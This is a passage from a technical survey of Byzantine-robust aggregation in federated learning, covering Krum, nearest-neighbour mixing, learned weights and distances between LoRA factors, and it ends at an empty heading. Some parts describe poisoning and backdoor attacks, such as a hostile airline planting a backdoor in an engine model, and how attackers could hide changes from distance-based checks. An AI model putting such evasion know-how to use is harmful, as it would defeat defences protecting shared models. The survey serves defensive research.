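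Any two lists share at least $n-2f$ members, so the mixed updates lie closer together than the originals. In the hospital example, an adult hospital's list contains all six adult hospitals and one children's hospital, while a children's hospital's list contains four children's hospitals and three adult hospitals. Mixing therefore shrinks the gap between the groups from 1 to $3/7\approx0.43$.

The table shows where training ends in that example, with no attackers and $f=3$. The honest average is 0.60.

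| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MultiKrum, $m=7$ | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Mixing helps Krum as much as switching to MultiKrum would, and it improves MultiKrum a little further.

If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

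To prove this, let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ clients, with average $\bar u_S$ and spread $V_S$, and let $i$ be a client in $S$.

1. $M_i$ and $S$ have the same size, and only $f$ clients lie outside $S$. One can therefore turn $S$ into $M_i$ by at most $f$ swaps, each of which replaces some $u_h$ from $S$ by some $u_b$ from outside.
2. The list includes $u_b$ but not $u_h$, so $u_b$ is at least as close to $u_i$. It follows that $\|u_b-u_h\|\le2\|u_i-u_h\|$.
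3. The difference $y_i-\bar u_S$ is the sum of these swaps divided by $n-f$, so

$$\|y_i-\bar u_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{(n-f)^2}\sum_{h\in S}\|u_i-u_h\|^2 .$$

4. The mean squared distance between two members of $S$ is $2V_S$. Averaging over all $i$ in $S$ shows that the mixed updates lie at a mean squared distance of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}V_S$ from $\bar u_S$.
5. That mean squared distance is the spread of the mixed updates plus the squared distance between their average and $\bar u_S$. The rule adds an error of at most $\kappa$ times the mixed spread, and combining the errors gives the factor $\kappa+1$.

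If $\kappa$ stays bounded, $\kappa'$ is of order $f/n$, the best order any rule can have. With 100 clients and $f=1$, the upper bound for Krum falls from 5.89 to 0.56, which is less than the 0.98 that Krum alone can reach in the worst case. But the constant 8 is large, so with 20 clients and $f=4$ the bound rises from 7.77 to 17.5. The theorem improves on Krum's bound only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients are Byzantine.

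Finding the neighbours takes order $n^2d$ time, like Krum itself. For Krum and MultiKrum the server does not even have to build the mixed updates. The difference between two of them is a sum $\sum_k a_ku_k$ whose weights add up to zero, and for such sums

$$\Bigl\|\sum_k a_ku_k\Bigr\|^2=-\frac12\sum_{k,l}a_ka_l\|u_k-u_l\|^2 .$$

The server can therefore compute all the new distances from the original distance table, choose the winners, and form a single weighted average of the original updates.

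### A limit that no remedy removes

Some of the error remains whatever the server does. In another version of the ten-hospital example, seven hospitals fit best at 0, three fit best at 1, and $f=3$. If the three are Byzantine, the honest average is 0. But three of the seven may be Byzantine instead, which leaves four honest hospitals at 0 and three at 1, with an average of $3/7$.

The server receives the same messages in both cases. Any value it returns is at least $3/14$ away from the honest average in one of them. The squared gradient there is at least 0.046, or 0.19 times the spread of the honest gradients, $G^2=12/49$. For general $n$ and $f$, the same construction gives a lower limit of

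$$\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,G^2 .$$

This is the order $(f/n)\,G^2$ that Allouah and colleagues cite as a limit for every algorithm. More rounds, a longer history or a better distance cannot lower it, because the Byzantine hospitals behave exactly like honest ones with different data. The server can do better only if it has information from outside the updates or if the clients agree more closely on what they share.

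### Tests of bucketing and mixing

In their 2023 experiments, Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The honest workers held very different data and used momentum with $\beta=0.9$. They tested each method against five attacks and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, under the attack that hurt it most.

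| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing raised every rule's worst result by at least 17 points, but even the best combination stayed 19 points below the 98.0% that plain averaging reached without attackers. Under the *little* attack, however, mixing lowered the geometric median's result from 92.0% to 81.3%.

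Mixing improved the trimmed mean by more than 50 points, although the trimmed mean's coefficient already has the optimal order without it. The theory does not explain this gain. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain it better than a worst-case one.

On CIFAR-10, with only two attackers among the 17 workers, bucketing with the coordinate-wise median reached about 10% accuracy under the *little* attack, even when the workers' data were fairly similar. Mixing did much better. These results come from the paper that proposed mixing, so they are not independent. They are the highest accuracies reached during training, not the final ones, and they do not include MultiKrum.

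### Learned weights

More recent defences are designed to use information that simple distances ignore. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* introduces FedLAW, which adjusts each client's weight during training. The server combines the clients' gradients using the current weights to build a trial model, and the clients then report their loss and gradient on that model. The server shifts weight towards combinations that lower the total weighted loss, caps each weight, and sets all but a fixed number of weights to zero.

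The tests used 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious, with heterogeneous data and five runs per setting. On CIFAR-10, with moderate heterogeneity and 40% of clients training on wrong labels, FedLAW reached 70.5%, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best competitor. With stronger heterogeneity and reversed gradients, FedLAW led the best competitor by about three points. Under the *little* attack, it only matched the strongest alternatives.

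Bulyan is a weak baseline at that level of attack. It needs at least 323 clients to tolerate 80 Byzantine ones, so its guarantee did not apply with 200. The comparison omits MultiKrum and nearest-neighbour mixing, and the evidence comes from FedLAW's developers. FedLAW also needs two message exchanges per training step, although it may need fewer steps.

The objective does not ensure that flexible weights balance the classes that remain after the server removes attackers, although the method's developers expect them to. In the example with six adult and four children's hospitals, if the cap lets six weights add up to 1, the server reaches the lowest possible weighted loss, zero, by training for adults alone.

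### Distances in a learned subspace

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, observe that the aggregated updates of past rounds lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Their server stores the last 50 aggregates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It projects the new updates onto those directions, selects several by Krum score, discards any of these with an unusually large component outside the subspace, and averages the rest.

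They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients whose data differed strongly, sampling ten clients each round. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all training rounds, with no attackers and with two. They designed the subspace attack to imitate the directions of honest updates.

| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Subspace attack | Time per round (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 7 |
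| MultiKrum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 8 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.7 | 1,312 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 45.2 | 406 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 39.6 | 76 |

Krum's accuracy is almost the same with and without attackers, so heterogeneity accounts for nearly all of its deficit. Without attackers, MultiKrum closes 25 points of the 31-point gap between Krum and the geometric median.

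Tripathi and colleagues write that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds MultiKrum under the subspace attack and under a second attack aimed at the stored aggregates. In their table, however, SpectralKrum is behind MultiKrum in six of the seven settings and ahead by 0.05 points in the other, and it takes about 160 times as long. They acknowledge that it gives no consistent benefit when malicious updates stay within the space of honest ones.

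The geometric median does best in every setting except the subspace attack, but it did very badly in the tests by Li and colleagues, possibly because their implementation tended to return something close to a single client's update. An operator should therefore test the implementation as well as the rule.

### A federation of four airlines

In a small federation, one or two clients can make up a whole data group. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, studied four simulated airlines that train a model to predict how many flight cycles an engine has left. Two airlines have engines with one type of fault, and the other two have engines with two types. Each airline holds data on 50 engines.

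Even with honest clients, plain averaging did no better than having each airline train alone. Its root-mean-square error was 17.95 cycles, compared with 17.92 for training alone and 13.77 for one model trained on all the data. When the airlines shared most of the network but kept their final layers private, the error fell to 15.02 cycles, which closed about 70% of the gap between plain averaging and training on all the data.

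One hostile airline planted a backdoor that made the model report failing engines as healthy. Against plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time without significantly changing accuracy on ordinary data. Krum alone cut the success rate about tenfold. Private final layers alone gave no protection, because the attack worked through the shared part of the model. Combining Krum with private final layers reduced the success rate to 2.8% but slightly lowered accuracy.

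With four clients and $f=1$, Krum compares each update with only one neighbour, so it always returns a member of the closest pair. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that Krum has no guarantee at this size. It was the only rule tested that withstood two attackers out of four, but each attacker reversed and enlarged its own update, which left the two malicious updates far apart. If the attackers had sent identical vectors, those would have formed the closest pair and Krum would have selected one of them.

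They repeated the study with six clients, enough for Krum with $f=1$ to meet its original condition, and reported that the findings held. With $f=2$, Krum would need seven. The result is encouraging for that one backdoor, but it does not show that Krum is safe in very small federations.

### Do robustness and learning conflict?

Mitra and colleagues see an inherent tension between selecting updates robustly and learning together. Clients join a federation to benefit from data they do not have, so the most useful participant may be one with unusual data. Distance rules favor updates that are close to the others, so they tend to exclude the clients whose data add most. The limit of order $(f/n)\,G^2$ shows that no rule can avoid this entirely.

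Most of the observed loss is avoidable. The unavoidable part is small when few clients are Byzantine, yet Krum loses tens of points of accuracy with no attacker at all. Rules that combine many updates lose much less. In the SpectralKrum tests, MultiKrum's accuracy without attackers was almost twice Krum's. Clients can also make the part they share less heterogeneous by keeping the layers on which they differ private. The airline study supports this, though only with a few simulated clients.

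This reply is convincing for large groups of honest clients but not for groups of $f$ or fewer. If three children's hospitals disagree with seven other hospitals and the server must tolerate three Byzantine clients, the children's hospitals cannot gain any influence through their updates. The federation can lower $f$ if it has other reasons to trust its members, such as contracts and audits, or it can train a separate model for the children's hospitals.

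## Why distances between LoRA factors mislead

Honest updates lie far apart partly because clients have different data. The gauge freedom of LoRA's factors adds a cause unrelated to data, since two clients can send different factors for exactly the same change to the model. A server that runs Krum on the factors may then treat identical updates as distant.

### One product, many factor pairs

Take a client's factors $B$ and $A$ of rank $r$, and any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $Q$. Then

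$$(BQ)(Q^{-1}A)=B\,(QQ^{-1})\,A=BA .$$

The client could send $BQ$ and $Q^{-1}A$ instead of $B$ and $A$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, and the model would change in the same way. The choice of $Q$ is called a gauge, a term from physics for a choice of description that does not affect the thing described.

If both factors have full rank $r$, every factorization of $BA$ into factors of the same shapes has the form $(BQ)(Q^{-1}A)$ for some invertible $Q$. If $B'A'=BA$, the columns of $B$ and $B'$ span the same $r$-dimensional space, so $B'=BQ$ for some invertible $Q$. Then $B(QA'-A)=0$, and because the columns of $B$ are independent, $A'=Q^{-1}A$. If the rank is lower, there are also factorizations that don't have this form. At the start of LoRA training, for example, $B=0$, so every $A$ gives the product zero.

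The table lists several ways the matrix $Q$ can change a factor pair, and the last column shows how much freedom each leaves in choosing $Q$ at rank 16.

| Kind of change | Effect on the factors | Choices at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Multiplies a column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$ by −1 | 65,536 |
| Permutation | Reorders the columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$ in the same way | about 21 trillion |
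| Rescaling | Multiplies a column of $B$ by a positive number and divides the matching row of $A$ by it | 16 free numbers |
| Rotation | Mixes the columns of $B$ without changing its overall size, and the rows of $A$ likewise ($Q^{-1}=Q^\top$) | 120 free numbers |
| General mixing | Allows any invertible $Q$ | 256 free numbers |

If reflections count as rotations, sign changes and permutations are special cases of rotation. Every general mixing is then a rotation followed by a rescaling and another rotation.

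None of this affects the distance between two products, $\|B_iA_i-B_jA_j\|$, because $Q$ cancels before the server subtracts anything. The trouble arises when the server compares the factors it receives, usually through the squared distance

$$\|B_i-B_j\|^2+\|A_i-A_j\|^2 .$$

Suppose a client sends a rank-two update $BA$, where the two columns of $B$ are perpendicular and of length 1, as are the two rows of $A$. A second client that sends the same update with its two components in the opposite order is at squared distance 8 from the first. If the second client instead flips the signs of both factors, which also leaves the update unchanged, the squared distance is 16. A client that sends only zeros is at squared distance $\|B\|^2+\|A\|^2=4$, so by this measure it is closer to the first client than the second client is in either case.

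Rotations can move a pair by at most twice its size, but rescaling can move it any distance. For example, a client can multiply $B$ by a million and divide $A$ by a million without changing the product $BA$.

### Krum on factors

A case with one-by-one matrices shows how distances between LoRA factors can mislead Krum. There are five clients and $f=1$, so each score has $5-1-2=2$ terms. All four honest clients propose a change of 1 but write it as different products. The Byzantine client proposes −0.25.

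| Client | Factors $(B,A)$ | Product | Two smallest squared distances between factors | Score on factors | Score on products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.50, 4.44 | 6.94 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 2.50, 4.44 | 6.94 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 1/3) | 1 | 4.44, 6.94 | 11.39 | 0 |
| 4 | (−3, −1/3) | 1 | 4.44, 12.28 | 16.72 | 0 |
| 5 (Byzantine) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 | 2.50, 2.50 | 5.00 | 3.13 |

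When Krum measures distances between the factors, it selects the Byzantine pair and moves the model in the wrong direction. The honest clients' products are identical, so if Krum measures distances between products instead, each honest client scores zero and Krum returns 1.

Other robust rules do no better on these factors. Krum with one more neighbour still selects client 5, whose score is 11.94, compared with 14.94 for clients 1 and 2. MultiKrum with $m=4$ includes client 5 and leaves out the honest client 4. The coordinate-wise median of the factors is (0.5, −1/3), and its product, −0.17, also has the wrong sign.

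Krum meets its guarantee here. The average of the four honest factor pairs is (0, 0), and the Byzantine pair is closer to it than any honest pair. Krum's squared error is 0.5, only 0.09 times the honest spread of 5.56. But the factors (0, 0) multiply to a change of 0, while every honest client submitted a change of 1. Measured on the products, the honest spread is zero, so a rule with a finite robustness coefficient must return exactly 1. Comparing factors instead gives these identical changes a large spread, so the guarantee allows a large error.

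*Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) requires any server rule to be gauge-invariant, meaning that its result stays the same when clients replace their factor pairs with others that have the same products. Krum meets this requirement when it measures distances between products, but not when it measures them between factors.

### Why a shared start helps

The four honest pairs in the example are far apart because each client chooses its factors independently. In practice, the server usually sends all clients the same factors to start each round, so their choices of factors stay much closer together.

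The first training step shows why. Let $G_i$ be the gradient of client $i$'s loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradients for the two factors are

$$\nabla_B=G_iA^\top,\qquad \nabla_A=B^\top G_i .$$

LoRA starts with $B=0$, so in the first step the gradient for $A$ is zero and only $B$ changes. After that step every client still has the same $A$, and two clients with the same product $BA$ must also have the same $B$. The rows of the random initial $A$ are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so at this point distances between the factors are almost proportional to distances between the products. At rank 16 with 4,096 columns, the ratio of the squared distances stays within about 13% of its typical value.

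Once $B$ is nonzero, both factors move. In the one-by-one case, let $g$ be the slope of a client's loss with respect to the product. A gradient step replaces $b$ by $b-\eta ga$ and $a$ by $a-\eta gb$. Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$b_{\text{new}}^2-a_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(b^2-a^2).$$

Small gradient steps hardly change $b^2-a^2$, so two clients that start from the same pair and arrive at the same product end up with nearly the same factors. In the Krum example, $b^2-a^2$ is 0 for (1, 1) and about 8.9 for (3, 1/3), so small gradient steps from a common start could not have produced both. The example describes clients that started from different factors or rewrote them after training.

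For larger matrices, $B^\top B-AA^\top$ stays constant if both factors have the same learning rate. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this law for continuous-time training and credits it to earlier work on factorised networks. At rank 16 this matrix contains 136 independent numbers. Fixing them leaves $Q$ with 120 of its 256 degrees of freedom, as many as a rotation has. A shared starting point therefore restricts rescaling more than rotation.

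Even with identical gauges, the distance between factors can misrepresent the distance between their products. Early in training, $B$ is small and $A$ is not. If $b=0.01$ and $a=1$, changing either by 0.03 gives the same factor distance, but the change in $b$ changes the product by 0.03, while the change in $a$ changes it by only 0.0003.

### What drives the factors apart

With more local steps, the clients' gauges can drift further apart. With $\eta g=0.01$, a thousand steps shrink $b^2-a^2$ by about 10%, and with slopes twice as steep, by about 33%. Clients with different data have different slopes, so their gauges drift at different rates. The conservation law also does not cover momentum or Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

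Refactorisation can undo the benefit of a shared start in a single step. A client may multiply its factors together and split the product again, for example to compress it with a singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes the product as a sum of terms $\sigma uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 and $\sigma$ is a positive number. Replacing $u$ and $v$ by $-u$ and $-v$ leaves the term unchanged, so the sign depends on the software, as does the way $\sigma$ is divided between the two factors. If two values of $\sigma$ are equal, the corresponding vectors can also be rotated together without changing the product. Two clients with the same product can therefore return quite different factors. This problem does not arise if the server refactorises once and sends everyone the result.

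A more basic problem arises when clients use different ranks, because a matrix with 8 columns cannot be subtracted from one with 16. The server can add eight columns of zeros to the smaller matrix, but the distance then depends on which columns of the larger matrix it matches with the original eight. In some systems for clients of unequal capacity, clients may also start a round with different factors. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen et al.) proposes one such system, GLoRA, which sends each client the components that suit its rank and past updates.

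Clients that start from different factors with the same product also learn different updates. Suppose one client starts from $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and another from $(3, 1/3)$, with the same data and learning rate $\eta$. To first order, a gradient step changes the product $ab$ by $-\eta g(a^2+b^2)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $ab$. The sum $a^2+b^2$ is 2 for the first client and about 9.11 for the second, so the second client's update to the product is more than four times as large.

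Rotations do not have this effect under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small batches. If a client starts from $BQ$ and $Q^\top A$, where $Q$ is a rotation, its gradient for the first factor is

$$G(Q^\top A)^\top=GA^\top Q .$$

This is the original gradient, rotated in the same way as $B$. The other factor's gradient also rotates with its factor, so at every step the client's factors are rotated copies of the original ones, and their product equals the original product.

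Adam breaks this symmetry because it divides each entry's step by an estimate of that entry's typical gradient size, and a rotation mixes entries that Adam scales differently. Li and colleagues prove in their atlas that SGD, with or without momentum, respects all rotations and reflections but no other gauge transformations, and that Adam and its variant AdamW respect only permutations and sign changes. The proof assumes full-rank factors and the same optimiser settings for all $r$ components.

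The atlas is a technical report written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. Its referees were also AI models, and their reviews led to repairs in 27 of its 41 numbered results. This is a reason for some caution about the claim that nothing beyond these symmetries survives, but the calculation above confirms the part about SGD and rotations.

Comparing products is therefore not enough if clients train with Adam from rotated copies of the same factors. Two honest clients with identical data would send different products, and no choice of distance could remove that difference. The server should send all clients the same factors wherever their ranks allow it.

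### How much drift experiments show

*FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on ordinary training. In its method, clients start each round from shared factors, train them, and rotate the results towards the previous round's factors before the server averages them. The rotation doesn't change the product of each client's factors. The main tests used RoBERTa-large at rank 4, with three clients whose data differed.

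They measured the gap between the product of the averaged factors and the average of the products. For $N$ clients this gap equals

$$-\frac1{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}(B_i-B_j)(A_i-A_j),$$

so it vanishes if all clients agree on either factor. It is an indirect measure of how far apart the factors are. The table shows it for three GLUE tasks, with the learning rate that worked best for each method.

| Task | Error without rotation | Error with rotation | Reduction | Learning rates |
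|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.0104 | 0.00087 | 12 times | 0.005 for both |
| RTE | 0.00191 | 0.00021 | 9 times | 0.005 for both |
| MNLI | 0.00398 | 0.00015 | 27 times | 0.02 without, 0.005 with |

The reduction on MNLI is hard to interpret because a lower learning rate alone keeps clients closer together. On QQP and RTE the learning rates were the same, and the error still fell about tenfold. This suggests that rotation accounts for much of the disagreement between factors, even when clients start from the same point. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods trained different models over 250 rounds.

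The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The next table gives the accuracy in percent for four ways of treating the factors before averaging, on SST-2 (two classes) and MNLI (three classes).

| Change to each client's factors | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 86.6 |
| Rescaling by one number to match the shared factors | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| Rotation towards the shared factors | 95.4 | 87.6 |
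| Random rotation | 54.1 | 31.8 |

Random rotations reduced the model's accuracy to chance, although they left every client's own update unchanged. Natural drift in these runs was much smaller, since removing it gained only a point on MNLI. Gains were larger elsewhere. With ten clients, using rotation to remove the drift raised accuracy on RTE, the smallest dataset, from 62.1% to 79.8%.

Rescaling did not help. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a single number cannot correct a difference in direction. Another possible explanation, based on the conservation law, is that clients with the same starting point have little difference in scale to correct.

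These tests concern averaging, but the same drift could affect Krum more because Krum depends on the order of the distances. If the rotations are fully random, the expected squared distance between the factors of two identical updates is twice the squared norm of one update's factor pair. A client that sends zeros is at half that squared distance from every other client, so Krum on factors would tend to select it.

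Chen and colleagues tested gauge dependence by rewriting factors without changing their products. They report that existing methods for averaging factors then gave inconsistent results, while GLoRA's inconsistency was close to zero. This confirms the algebra but doesn't estimate how much factors drift naturally during training. Their accuracy results suggest that drift reduces accuracy only slightly in simple settings. With three clients, equal ranks and ten local steps per round, GLoRA beat plain factor averaging by an average of about 0.9 points across the GLUE tasks. Part of this small gain may come from averaging products more accurately.

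Trained adapters behave as the algebra predicts. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) changed the gauge of six LoRA adapters, three of rank 16 and three of rank 8. The adapters' predictions stayed the same, but several decisions based on the gradients of the factors changed, including which components ranked as important, which gradients exceeded a size limit, and which parts a compression method would remove. Kim did not study distances between clients, but they depend on the gauge for the same reason as the gradients.

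Kim also measured how unbalanced paired matrices are without deliberate rescaling. In eight public models, equalising the norms of paired attention matrices required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so the norms differed by at most a factor of about 1.4. Because these matrices are not LoRA adapters, the result is only a rough indication of how unbalanced LoRA factors might be.

Even such a mild imbalance can affect Krum. Rescaling (1, 1) by 0.837 gives about (0.84, 1.19), at a squared distance of 0.06 from the original pair, or 3% of the pair's squared size. If honest clients move their factors only slightly in each round, this gauge difference can exceed every real difference between them.

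For honest clients that share a starting point, use equal ranks, take few local steps and do not refactorise, distances between factors probably retain much of the information in the products. A Byzantine client need not meet these conditions. An operator can test the honest case by running a few rounds without attackers and comparing the clients' Krum scores computed from factor distances with those computed from product distances.

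### Checks on one factor at a time

Some servers inspect or aggregate the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, which loses the connection between a client's two factors. In the Krum example, multiplying $B$ from client 1 by $A$ from client 2 gives −1, although both clients are honest and proposed 1. Running Krum once on the $B$ values and once on the $A$ values selects 0.5 and −0.5, the two factors of the Byzantine client.

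Those two numbers also fall within the ranges of the honest values, −3 to 3 for $B$ and −1 to 1 for $A$, so a test for unusual values in either factor would accept the Byzantine pair. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that checks on each factor alone can also pass a pair whose product harms the model in federated fine-tuning.

Limiting the size of each factor limits the size of the product, because $\|BA\|\le\|B\|\,\|A\|$, but does not restrict its direction. If the server accepts $|B|\le 3$ and $|A|\le 1$, it accepts any product from −3 to 3. A stricter limit of 2 on $B$ would reject clients 3 and 4, even though they propose the same change as client 1. A limit on the norm of the product treats all four honest clients alike.

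## How to compute a meaningful distance between low-rank updates

Because the model uses only the product $BA$, the simplest way to compare two clients is to measure the Frobenius distance between their products, which is the Euclidean distance over all matrix entries. The server can compute this distance exactly from the factors without forming either product.

### The trace formula

The inner product $\langle X,Y\rangle$ of two matrices of the same shape is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It equals $\operatorname{tr}(X^\top Y)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The squared distance is

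$$\|X-Y\|^2=\langle X,X\rangle+\langle Y,Y\rangle-2\langle X,Y\rangle .$$

For two low-rank products, each inner product has the form

$$\langle B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2\rangle=\operatorname{tr}(A_1^\top B_1^\top B_2A_2)=\operatorname{tr}\bigl[(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)\bigr].$$

The last step moves $A_1^\top$ from the front to the back, which leaves the trace unchanged. Both brackets are $r\times r$ matrices.

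In the earlier example, two clients send the same rank-two update, whose factors have perpendicular columns and rows of length 1, but the second client swaps the two components. Both brackets are $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and their product is the identity, which has trace 2. Each update also has a squared norm of 2, so the squared distance between the updates is $2+2-4=0$, while the squared distance between their factors was 8.

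For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, each bracket takes $4096\times16\times16$ multiplications, so an inner product takes about 2.1 million. Forming one dense product takes about 268 million. With 100 clients, the server needs 4,950 inner products between clients and 100 squared norms, which take about 10.6 billion multiplications per weight matrix. Forming all the dense products and comparing them entry by entry would take about 110 billion. At two bytes per number, the dense products would fill 3.4 gigabytes, while the factors take 26 megabytes.

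The trace formula saves less arithmetic at higher ranks, because the number of multiplications it needs grows with $r^2$. At rank 64 it needs 169 billion, compared with 190 billion for forming the full matrices, although the factors still take only a thirty-second of the memory.

### Layers, scale factors and unequal ranks

LoRA multiplies each product by a scale factor $s=\alpha/r$, and a model usually has many adapted matrices. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) gives the complete formula for clients $i$ and $j$:

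$$K(i,j)=\sum_{\ell}s_{i,\ell}\,s_{j,\ell}\operatorname{tr}\bigl[(B_{i,\ell}^\top B_{j,\ell})(A_{j,\ell}A_{i,\ell}^\top)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ runs over the adapted matrices. The squared distance between the two clients is $K(i,i)+K(j,j)-2K(i,j)$.

The formula also works for unequal ranks, without padding the smaller factors with zeros or matching their columns to those of the larger ones. If client $i$ uses rank 8 and client $j$ uses rank 16, the bracketed matrices are $8\times16$ and $16\times8$, so their product is still square.

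The scale factors matter most in this case. With $\alpha=16$, a client of rank 8 has $s=2$ and a client of rank 16 has $s=1$. If both make the same change $W$ to the model, their unscaled products are $W/2$ and $W$, so the squared distance between them is $\|W\|^2/4$ instead of 0. The server should set $\alpha$, because a Byzantine client that reported its own value could shrink or enlarge its update at will.

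If all clients start the round from the same factors $B_g$ and $A_g$, client $i$'s update is $B_iA_i-B_gA_g$. The common term $B_gA_g$ cancels in the difference between two clients' updates, so the server can compute distances from the products $B_iA_i$ alone. The server does need to subtract $B_gA_g$ before computing norms or angles, because otherwise an adapter that has grown over many rounds dominates them and all clients' updates appear to point the same way.

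A large common term also causes rounding errors. Suppose two products have squared norms of about 100 and lie at a squared distance of 0.000001. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so subtracting the inner products returns mostly rounding error. The server can use double precision, or it can rewrite the difference as

$$B_iA_i-B_jA_j=(B_i-B_j)A_i+B_j(A_i-A_j)$$

and apply the trace formula to the two terms on the right. When the factors are close, both terms are small and little precision is lost. This roughly doubles the cost.

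### Krum and MultiKrum on products

Krum and MultiKrum select clients using only squared distances, so they need no gauge fixing. Their robustness bounds also carry over. The Krum proof by Chen and colleagues, who studied wrong guesses of $f$, expands squared distances into norms and inner products and uses no other properties of the vectors. A $p\times q$ matrix with the Frobenius inner product is a vector with $pq$ entries, so every step still holds. In these bounds, the error and the honest spread are both distances between products.

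The guarantee covers the average of the selected products, so it doesn't apply if the server selects clients by their products but then averages their factors.

Summing over layers lets the layers with the most variation dominate the distance, as they already do when Krum compares ordinary vectors. If honest updates typically differ ten times as much in one layer as in another, the first layer contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distance, and an attacker can hide a large change in the second. The server can instead run Krum separately in each layer. With Euclidean distances, this does not weaken the guarantee, because if the squared error in each layer is at most $\kappa$ times the honest spread in that layer, adding up the layers gives the same bound for the whole update. However, the result may combine layers from different clients that were never trained together.

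*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) compares only the angle between updates in each layer. The trace formula can compute these angles for LoRA updates, but the robustness bound does not cover them. Multiplying an update by a thousand leaves its cosine distance from the original at zero, so a server that uses angles also has to limit the norms. The paper's "Bulyan" baseline is MultiKrum, since it averages the $m$ updates with the lowest Krum scores.

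Product distances also fail if clients start from different random $A$ matrices. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of document-level LoRA adapters, points out that two such adapters differ even when they receive the same gradient $G$. After one step from $B=0$, the product is proportional to $GA^\top A$, which keeps only the part of $G$ in the directions of $A$'s rows. For two independent random choices of $A$, the expected cosine between the products is about $r/q$, or 0.004 at rank 16 with 4,096 columns, so honest clients with identical data would send almost perpendicular updates.

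Krum would then select a client that sends zero, as it does when honest clients' factors are randomly rotated. With ten clients, $f=1$ and honest products of squared norm $N$, that client scores $7N$ and the other nine score about $13N$. Comparing products therefore also requires clients to start from the same $A$.

### Does a small distance mean similar behaviour?

If two products differ by $D$, an input $x$ to that layer produces outputs that differ by $Dx$, and $\|Dx\|\le\|D\|\,\|x\|$. A small Frobenius distance therefore guarantees similar outputs for every input of moderate size. A large distance may still have little effect, because real inputs may rarely point in the directions on which $D$ acts.

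Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with mean squares of 100 and 1. Changing the weight on the first input by 0.1 causes a mean squared change in the output of $0.01\times100=1$. The same change to the second weight causes a mean squared change of 0.01. The two weight changes have the same Frobenius norm, but the first has a hundred times the mean squared effect.

A server with typical inputs to the layer, for example from public text, can correct for this. It computes $C$, the average of $xx^\top$ over those inputs, and replaces $A_2A_1^\top$ in the trace formula with $A_2CA_1^\top$. The resulting squared distance is the mean squared difference between the layer's outputs under the two updates. It is still gauge-invariant and comes from an inner product, so Krum's bounds still hold.

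But this correction helps an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. Backdoor triggers are unusual inputs, and $C$ gives little weight to directions that rarely occur in ordinary text. A client could make a large change in those directions while adding almost nothing to its distance from the honest updates. The plain Frobenius distance treats all directions alike, so it is the safer choice for selecting clients, even though it predicts ordinary behaviour less well.

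Different weights can also produce identical behaviour. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) describes symmetries of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Rotating an ordinary attention head's queries and keys in the same way leaves its output unchanged. Rotating two of the head's coordinates changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank two, so LoRA can express the rotation if it adapts both matrices. The products of the LoRA factors would then lie far apart while the models behaved identically. This is a smaller problem than gauge freedom in the factors, because the loss is flat along such a rotation and honest training has little tendency to move the weights this way.

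Experiments show that the products of adapters' low-rank factors carry a great deal of information about behaviour. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a network to predict, from weights alone, how well adapters for a three-billion-parameter language model would answer science questions. Its mean error was 0.32 percentage points when it received a standard form of each product, while three networks that received raw factors had errors between 0.77 and 1.29 points. These results do not test the Frobenius distance, which weights all directions equally, because a trained network can learn which directions matter.

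### When the server needs gauge fixing

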